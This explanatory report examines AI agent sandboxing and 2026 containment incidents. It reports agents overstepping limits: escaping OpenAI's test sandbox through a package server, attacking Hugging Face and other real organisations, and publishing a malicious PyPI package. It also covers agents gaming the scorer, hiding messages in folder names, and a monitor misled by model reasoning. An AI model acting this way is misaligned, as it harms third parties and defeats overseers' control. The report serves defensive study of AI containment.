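A credential proxy, like the relay for GitHub, handles the second case by adding the real key outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes does this for the keys that agents use to contact AI services. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only for sites the user has approved. The user has to set this up, because Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to replace the placeholder, and the setting that allows this is still experimental.

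A credential proxy keeps an attacker from stealing a credential but not from misusing it. By default, Docker lets programs in the sandbox ask the developer's computer to sign in to other machines with the developer's private keys. The keys never enter the sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy them. But while the session lasts, the attacker can use the agent to sign in as the developer. The branch check in Claude Code's GitHub relay protects more because it limits what the agent can do with the credential.

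In Lampson's terms, these proxies are trusted helpers, and they have access to the most valuable secrets. Anthropic found that the established components of its sandboxes, such as the software that runs virtual machines, had been dependable, but the network proxy its own engineers had written failed in the Cowork case.

### Two sandboxes around one agent

In July 2026 the software company Red Hat published a small benchmark to support its argument that a coding agent needs two sandboxes. The inner sandbox was OpenShell, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that limits which files a program can use and which sites it can contact. The outer sandbox was Red Hat's own product, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

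The testers set up the same coding agent, with the same model, in the virtual machine alone, in OpenShell alone, and in both together. They tried two attacks on each setup. The first imitated an agent that had obeyed instructions planted in a proposed code change and was sending its environment variables, which often include access keys, to an attacker's server. The testers ran the sending command themselves, rather than through the model, to see what would happen if the agent had already been fooled. In the second attack, they used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to try to alter a harmless marker file, then checked whether the change appeared in a new container on the same machine.

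| Protection | What it let through | Sending data out | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | All ordinary network traffic | Data leaked | Contained |
| OpenShell only | Traffic to the model's server, and calls to the shared kernel | Blocked | Spread to another container |
| Both | Traffic to the model's server, and calls to the virtual machine's own kernel | Blocked | Contained |

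The virtual machine had no rule about where data could go, so it let the data leave. OpenShell relies on the kernel to enforce its rules, so a kernel flaw defeated it. Only the agent with both sandboxes withstood both attacks.

This result is good evidence that the two products protect against different dangers. We can't infer much from it about how often either one fails, since Red Hat chose one attack for each product's known gap and sells one of the products. Only one sandbox was effective against each attack, which differs from the usual argument for layers, that a second barrier catches what gets past the first. If a developer wrote a careless network rule, the virtual machine would still let the data out.

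An attack that combined the two methods might do better. Red Hat notes that a kernel flaw could in principle let an attacker tamper with OpenShell, because OpenShell shares a kernel with the agent. This still seems to be true when OpenShell runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who took over the virtual machine's kernel could perhaps disable the network rules and send data out without leaving the virtual machine. The benchmark didn't include such an attack, but the possibility is one reason to enforce network rules on a separate machine.

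OpenShell's rule in the benchmark was also very strict, because it let the agent contact only the server running the model. Under that rule, an agent fixing the shop's bug could not download a package or upload its work. Each site the developer allowed for those purposes would be another way data could leave, and the virtual machine would not block it.

### Asking to act outside the sandbox

When the sandbox blocks something the agent needs, the agent can ask for an exception. In Codex, the agent stops at the boundary and requests approval for one action, which a person or a second model reviews. An approved action runs outside the sandbox. If the reviewing model refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the agent to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI calls choosing a model as the reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same whoever reviews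 the requests.

In Claude Code, Claude can similarly request to rerun a command without the sandbox after the sandbox blocks it. Depending on the user's settings, a person or a model decides, or Claude Code approves or refuses automatically. Users can also turn this option off.

Conitzer's escape route ends the AI's work, whereas an approved request lets a coding agent continue with more access. Containment therefore depends partly on the reviewer's judgement. But being able to make a request also gives an agent stuck at the boundary a better option than searching for a gap. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals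 the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person would have had to deal with 3 requests instead of 720.

The reviewer is a separate model because the agent's training rewards finishing the task, which puts pressure on it to treat the boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. In tests with invented cases, it refused 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent had gone too far by itself, and 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data.

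Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss harm the agent does inside, such as deleting the shop's code. They advise against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

Anthropic designed the first version of Cowork without any such exit. Most of its users are not programmers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to expect them to judge technical commands. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant an exception. This made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The engineers therefore moved the agent's main program outside, so that it could still communicate with the user and help find the fault. The code that the agent executed still ran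 in the virtual machine.

### Approvals that nobody reads

An approval protects the user only if somebody considers the request. Sandboxes help by reducing the number of requests. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use of Claude Code, but it did not say how many people or sessions the figure covered.

Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate of about 93 per cent in May 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing model, which examines every request it gets, approves about 99 per cent.

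A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews commands in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

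The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose shop might go offline. They also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its reviewing model does better than people. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it would probably persist in ordinary use.

Fewer testers read the prompts as a session went on, which suggests a further benefit of sandboxing. If sandboxing cuts a session from 60 prompts to 10, the user never reaches the stage at which almost nobody was reading. The study didn't test this. Even early in a session, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so fewer prompts would not be enough to make people reliable reviewers.

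A reviewing model avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but an agent can keep sending it requests. Auto mode hands the decision back to the user after three refusals in a row. Suppose the reviewer approves 11 per cent of dangerous requests and its mistakes are independent. An agent that makes three such requests then has about a 30 per cent chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.89³) before the user has to decide.

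Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded when Codex used its reviewing model and 19.03 per cent when Codex had full access. The reviewing model may not account for all of that difference, because full access also removes the sandbox. Claude's reviewer can have made little difference, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts against the Claude models succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

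### Going without a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI has seen some users respond to interruptions from the sandbox by switching to full access, which removes it, and others by writing rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. A sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had approved every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

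A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. These rules also weaken the sandbox, because a rule that approves a command also approves Claude's request to run it outside the sandbox, without prompting the user. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

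In the SideKernel survey, published in October 2026, Prasakis also asked why many of the 68 agent users had no sandbox. Respondents could choose several answers. Six of the seven who had stopped using one said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Most of the 35 who had never used one had never considered it. Among those 35, 11 knew of no good options, 9 said the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and 4 had looked into it but found it too difficult.

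Friction therefore seems to explain why people stop using sandboxes better than it explains why most never start, but seven former users are too few for a firm conclusion. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

The survey may also have missed some sandboxes. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used one also said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. If all seven had that sandbox turned on, nearly half of the agent users had some kind of sandbox, compared with the 38 per cent that Prasakis reports. But 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may never have turned it on.

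Default settings matter a great deal if most people never think about sandboxes. On a developer's computer, Codex starts with its sandbox on and asks the user to approve exceptions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Unless users on those plans change the settings, a model reviews Claude's commands, but no sandbox confines them.

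## The package server at OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes that let through much less than the ones around a programmer's coding agent. In July 2026, agents escaped one of these test sandboxes through the server that supplied their software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about the sandbox comes from a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August.

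### Why the agents had a package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in software and develop a working attack on it. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model, to find out which safeguards the model needs. To measure the most a model can do, the company turns off the filters that block attacks in its public products. The sandbox then has to make up for the missing filters while containing agents that are good at breaking into computers and have instructions to break into one.

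Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Each run had its own container with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs had no internet access. But an agent studying an unfamiliar program may need a debugger, or a library that the program depends on, and testers can't always predict what it will need. Many runs therefore needed a way to install packages.

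OpenAI ran a package server inside its own network instead of letting the containers contact public package registries directly. The server used Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. When an agent asked for a package, the server supplied a stored copy or fetched one from outside. OpenAI says it chose this setup to reduce direct contact with the outside and to make installation more reliable. Both reasons are sensible, because one server is easier to restrict and watch than thousands of containers, and a stored copy remains available when a public registry breaks down. In its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with package installation as the only permitted use of the network.

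### How the server undid the nesting

Each agent in this environment ran in a container inside a virtual machine, and network controls outside the virtual machine blocked connections to the internet. On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines around them. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package server.

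The network controls had to let agents reach the server, and the server had to reach the internet to fetch packages. This gave agents an indirect path to the internet, which only the server's own software limited to packages. Agents found flaws in that software that OpenAI hadn't known about, and used them to make the server send other requests for them. According to OpenAI, they never had to break the virtual machine. They didn't need to leave the container either, because agents had already reached the internet through the server on 8 July, the day before the first reported takeover of a virtual machine.

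Separate layers can share a failure like this one, so it is wrong to multiply their failure rates. The case also fits Lampson's rule that a helper answering requests from a confined program must be either trusted or confined. OpenAI trusted a large commercial product, written for programming teams, to withstand agents that were practising attacks on software.

The server also stored files, and agents in different sandboxes used it to leave each other messages. At first they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given many runs the same credential for the server. The shared credential must also have made it harder to tell which agent had done what, although OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks that its network controls were supposed to reduce.

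The clearest account of the messages comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They understand that Artifactory was not specifically designed to keep users from seeing each other's activity. Agents first noticed other agents by seeing their package requests. The container, the virtual machine and the network controls were meant to keep agents from reaching the outside world, but this opening connected one sandbox to another.

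Messages between sandboxes make every other weakness worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). If they can also exchange messages, thousands of agents can use the flaw to get out, instead of only those that found it, and the discovery outlasts the run. Babcock and colleagues had advised developers to stop an AI from accumulating knowledge from one run to the next. OpenAI erased the work in each container but left a shared place where agents could keep notes.

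### From the first message to the restart

The trouble began in training, where OpenAI's models used the same kind of sandbox. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it could not access. It tried to reach them through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents began finding such notes and writing their own.

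By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

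OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that hacking looks normal in a test of hacking. A monitoring tool can't easily distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking the systems around it, and people who expect hacking may be slow to worry when it reaches those systems. But the staff on 27 June already knew the agents were attacking the wrong thing and let them continue.

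The run continued until late on 4 July, when the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, discovered that agents had administrator control and took the server offline. Its engineers rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. They told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

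OpenAI writes that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or did not see its significance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. They therefore repaired the compromised server without asking whether a sandbox with such a server in it could contain these agents.

Agents were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July. That afternoon an agent found a new way to leave messages by writing them in folder names, much as Lampson's service hid data in the amount of a bill. Restricting what agents may store does not stop them from leaving messages if they can still choose the folder names.

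OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and internet access existed, so rebuilding the server erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. When OpenAI later examined that training, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often, especially when a tool they expected was missing, and that some had earned rewards for it. After the rebuild, the same model returned to a slightly stronger sandbox with the same layout. Conitzer's worry about restarts was that each small repair would look reasonable, as this one did.

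### The intrusion and its discovery

METR reports that OpenAI's new tests launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, an average of over 500 an hour. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

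The attack was an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. METR's investigators think most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI says the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

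According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. In a later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company identified the customer content accessed as five datasets apparently related to the tests.

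Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on the package server led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident, after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

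Agents had been able to reach the internet for more than eleven days when OpenAI's alert came, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took over a machine that ran the package server.

### Rebuilding the sandbox

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and required every run in this research environment to take place inside a small virtual machine. It also initially denied the runs all outgoing network access. It later removed the package server from the environment. OpenAI acknowledged that its strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

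The permanent design restores some openings. High-risk or untrusted code must now run inside a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also requires stronger isolation for software that only processes a model's output, since that output could compromise the software too. This is worth doing, but it would not have prevented the July escape, in which at least some of the containers were already running inside a virtual machine.

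Two separate layers now restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, so the second should still hold if an agent takes control of the sandbox. OpenAI also wants to prevent a run, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. In July, however, the agent went through the package server even though a network control outside the virtual machine held. An agent can also get past both new layers if both allow traffic to the same faulty service.

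Much therefore depends on how OpenAI handles its shared services. It is isolating, restricting or replacing those that high-risk runs can still reach, and it has removed some that might be vulnerable. It says it wants to ensure that a single compromised run or service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network. That is also the right standard for judging the old design, which did not meet it.

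#### Internet pages from a store

High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web pages, they can use a service that supplies cached copies. Other research runs can use the same service to fetch live pages, but OpenAI must approve each case.

The earlier version of this service, WebCache, had also been an escape path. On 26 May, agents with access to it found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, used them to write to Hugging Face, and set up a relay program there. A service that only returns pages saved beforehand would be much safer, because requests for them don't have to leave OpenAI's network. If it fetches live pages, it accepts requests from inside the network and makes connections outside it, as the package server does.

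Saved pages are also less useful, because an agent that needs this week's documentation, or a page nobody thought to save, can't do its task. Case-by-case approval restores some of that usefulness, but someone has to spend time on each case. OpenAI publishes no estimate of how many tasks this affects.

#### Stopping runs sooner

Before the incident, OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning and actions of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the runs covered, although the figure varies widely.

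OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates the monitors' ability a little, since OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour by studying the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped little if the response had been the same as on 27 June.

The new rule about responses may therefore matter more than the monitors. After an alert of the highest severity, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, as staff found when they investigated, so the rule would have stopped that run if OpenAI had classed the alert as that severe. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come two hours before agents read the secrets. The rule will also interrupt harmless work whenever responders need more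 than half an hour to clear a false alarm.

OpenAI is building tools that can halt all runs of a given type, agent or task at once, and others that end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. It is also adding tripwires based on deception, like the hidden ones that Babcock and colleagues recommended, and continually using its own models to attack the new boundaries. These attacks address the changes that engineers keep making to the systems around a sandbox after testing it, which a careful initial design can't.

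### The pause in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. During that time it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

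The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Such a model would be harder for any sandbox to contain.

The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run on 28 August under the new requirements, while still holding back some smaller experiments. This was closer to the careful restart that Conitzer accepts than to the complete stop that the informal theorem assumes.

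The move to new sandboxes delayed safety research as well as work that made models more capable. OpenAI gave safety research priority, but ExploitGym, which the company had used to assess how dangerous its models might be, was unavailable for a time. In mid-August many training runs and evaluations of Astra were still waiting for their new sandboxes. OpenAI describes the total as "great cost and delays to frontier research" and gives no separate figures for the virtual machines, the network layers or the replacement of services.

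### Bad design or misaligned models

Security specialists have tended to blame the sandbox. In the view of Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, the connection to a package service meant the environment was never truly sealed (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Khlaaf, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, contrasts this setup with the air gaps common at those plants. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary".

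Keirstead's judgement is much more persuasive about the live connection than about the packages, if it means that the agents needed none. ExploitGym is meant to measure what an agent can discover by itself, so nothing on the internet was part of the task. OpenAI could have installed the packages before taking the agent offline, as the cloud version of Codex does by default, or given each run a private server with a fixed set of packages and no connection to anything else.

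With either choice, the agent may lack a tool it needs, and the test might then understate what the model can do. Testers who want to know the worst it can do have some reason to care about that. A large fixed collection of packages would reduce the problem, though somebody would have to keep it up to date. The remaining error seems unlikely to have justified the connection to the internet.

In its defence, OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox and that the agents combined previously unknown flaws. This is a fair excuse for not knowing about a particular flaw, but a weaker one for a layout in which one flaw in one product opened a way to the internet. It hardly excuses the restart on 7 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had already taken over the server once.

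The other explanation is that the models should not have tried. OpenAI names four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. Some agents refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical".

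METR's findings are good evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned, with some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so their report isn't enough to judge whether the sandbox was well designed.

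Experiments by OpenAI suggest that whether a model attacks the systems around it depends heavily on the model and its instructions. The company built a simulated version of the test, with decoys, to see whether a model would do this when its task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in products, did so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another preliminary experiment, giving a model the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses could cut its tendency to attack by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI published the Astra result shortly before releasing Astra, and a model that recognised the decoys would also have left them alone. Even so, a plain instruction to stay within bounds seems to have been an easy safeguard, and the July tests lacked it.

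Some experts doubt that the agents were out of control in any deep sense. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, told Scientific American that this was not a case of AI "running amok". Bruce Schneier, who writes about security, similarly argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that the incident was "a major security failure" but also shows that models, like genies, can do what people ask in ways that they don't want. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on one assessment of the model's intent at the start, when it should have reassessed the risk each time a long-running agent gained a new ability.

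Misalignment explains why the agents looked for a way out, but not why they found one or kept it for so long. OpenAI had deliberately removed the filters from models skilled at hacking, and a sandbox for such models has to hold even when they misbehave. Its design and the decision of 27 June therefore seem to deserve more of the blame for the intrusion than the models' training does.

Better sandbox design may not be enough to contain later models. An OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth anonymously said that the company always tries to patch the gaps its models find but can't patch everything "that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, favours stronger containment but wants people to prepare for when even the best practices fall short. The July incident is weak evidence that they will, because OpenAI was some way from best practice at the time.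 It resumed hacking tests with a live connection through a shared server two days after discovering that agents had taken over that server.

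## Test environments that were more open than intended

OpenAI knew that its package server was an opening, but not how much could get through it. In several other tests in 2026, people were wrong about where the boundary was or how well they could enforce it. In some, nobody knew that an opening existed. In others, the testers had given the model false information about where it was. In one, the alarm worked but the automatic stop did not.

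### Choosing a sandbox for each test

Careful evaluators decide what a test needs before they build its sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes tools and guidelines that the UK government's AI Security Institute released in August 2025 for doing this. The tools work with Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations.

The guidelines separate three choices. Tooling covers what the model may use, including whether it may run code. Host isolation determines how well the sandbox protects the host machine. Network isolation determines which outside systems the model can contact. A test of whether a model can correct a spreadsheet might require running code but not internet access, and an ordinary container would probably be enough. A hacking test needs much stronger host isolation, so the toolkit also supports virtual machines.

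Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model asks for. The model therefore can't reach Inspect directly, but the institute recognises that a model might one day attack it through the data the sandbox sends back.

The three choices are independent, so a strong setting for one doesn't make up for a weak setting for another. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an example from the institute's own tests in July 2026. The agents in a hacking exercise ran in virtual machines and never tried to break out of them, but the institute had deliberately given them open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

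In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. One agent posted public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems but couldn't keep the runs separate once every agent could write to the same website.

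The institute knew that the test environment had open internet access. It had decided that this was an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default.

### A connection that should not have been there

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. Across six of them, Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

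All seven runs were capture-the-flag hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. In these exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the sandbox was connected to the internet. Anthropic also set no limits in the prompt on where Claude could look for the text.

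In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its target, a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most elaborate damage. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

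The connection was already open, and weak passwords and other basic mistakes at the victims' end gave access to their systems. This didn't require an unknown software flaw of the kind that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

The opening had gone unnoticed for about six months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the break-ins either. Anthropic missed some transcripts from runs with internet access in its first review. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

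OpenAI's models were also online in Irregular's tests, which OpenAI attributes to an error in setting up the test environment. The models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

It is less clear why the connection existed. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of what the models could do. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration, but it also blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Perhaps some people at Irregular wanted a connection and nobody compared that with what Anthropic was telling the model. Trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox before each run could have revealed the connection.

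### Telling a model that it is offline

The false statement in the prompt was a separate fault from the open connection. Irregular could have made the statement true by closing the connection. If Anthropic had corrected the statement instead, the connection would still have been open, but Claude would have had less reason to treat the companies it found as part of the exercise. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a convincing company website alone that it has left the exercise.

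Anthropic at first gave this explanation a lot of weight. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing what it found as part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task.

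The evidence for the new view comes partly from rerunning the incidents. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from different points after editing the information in front of the model. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also gave individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

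The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, which looked encouraging in July, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode.

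A more accurate prompt would therefore probably have helped most with Opus 4.7, which misunderstood what it was allowed to attack. It probably wouldn't have been enough for Mythos 5. The British test also suggests this, since internet access there was deliberate and Mythos 5 still took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. The comparison isn't decisive, however, because the institute can't yet tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

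Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of these tests, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, which makes the figures hard to interpret. A simulation can hardly test whether a model behaves well when it wrongly thinks it is in one, and testing on the real internet would put other people at risk.

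A monitor can also pick up a mistaken or convenient belief from the model it watches. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors check a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried them on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that check and block actions during a run reliably caught this behaviour.

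### From descriptions to instructions

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review and found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else was in place to stop Claude.

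Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced safeguards now have to agree to a set of practices. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default and should allow connections only to the service that runs the model. The keys to that service should stay outside the sandbox. Testers have to verify this setup before every evaluation. Testers should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

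The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the sandbox, a description of it can become false, and the model may then treat a real connection as part of the scenario. An instruction not to use the internet still applies when the model finds a connection. It only works if the model follows it, so it can supplement the network block but not replace it.

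A further layer is a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found that models had used various errors in the sandboxes, but none of these errors had led to outside systems being compromised. Configuration mistakes seem to be fairly common, which is a good reason not to let a test's safety depend on avoiding all of them.

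Sealed sandboxes also make some tests impossible. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope. The company paused third-party hacking tests of its unreleased models while it introduced these measures. It also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Escapes that the testers asked for

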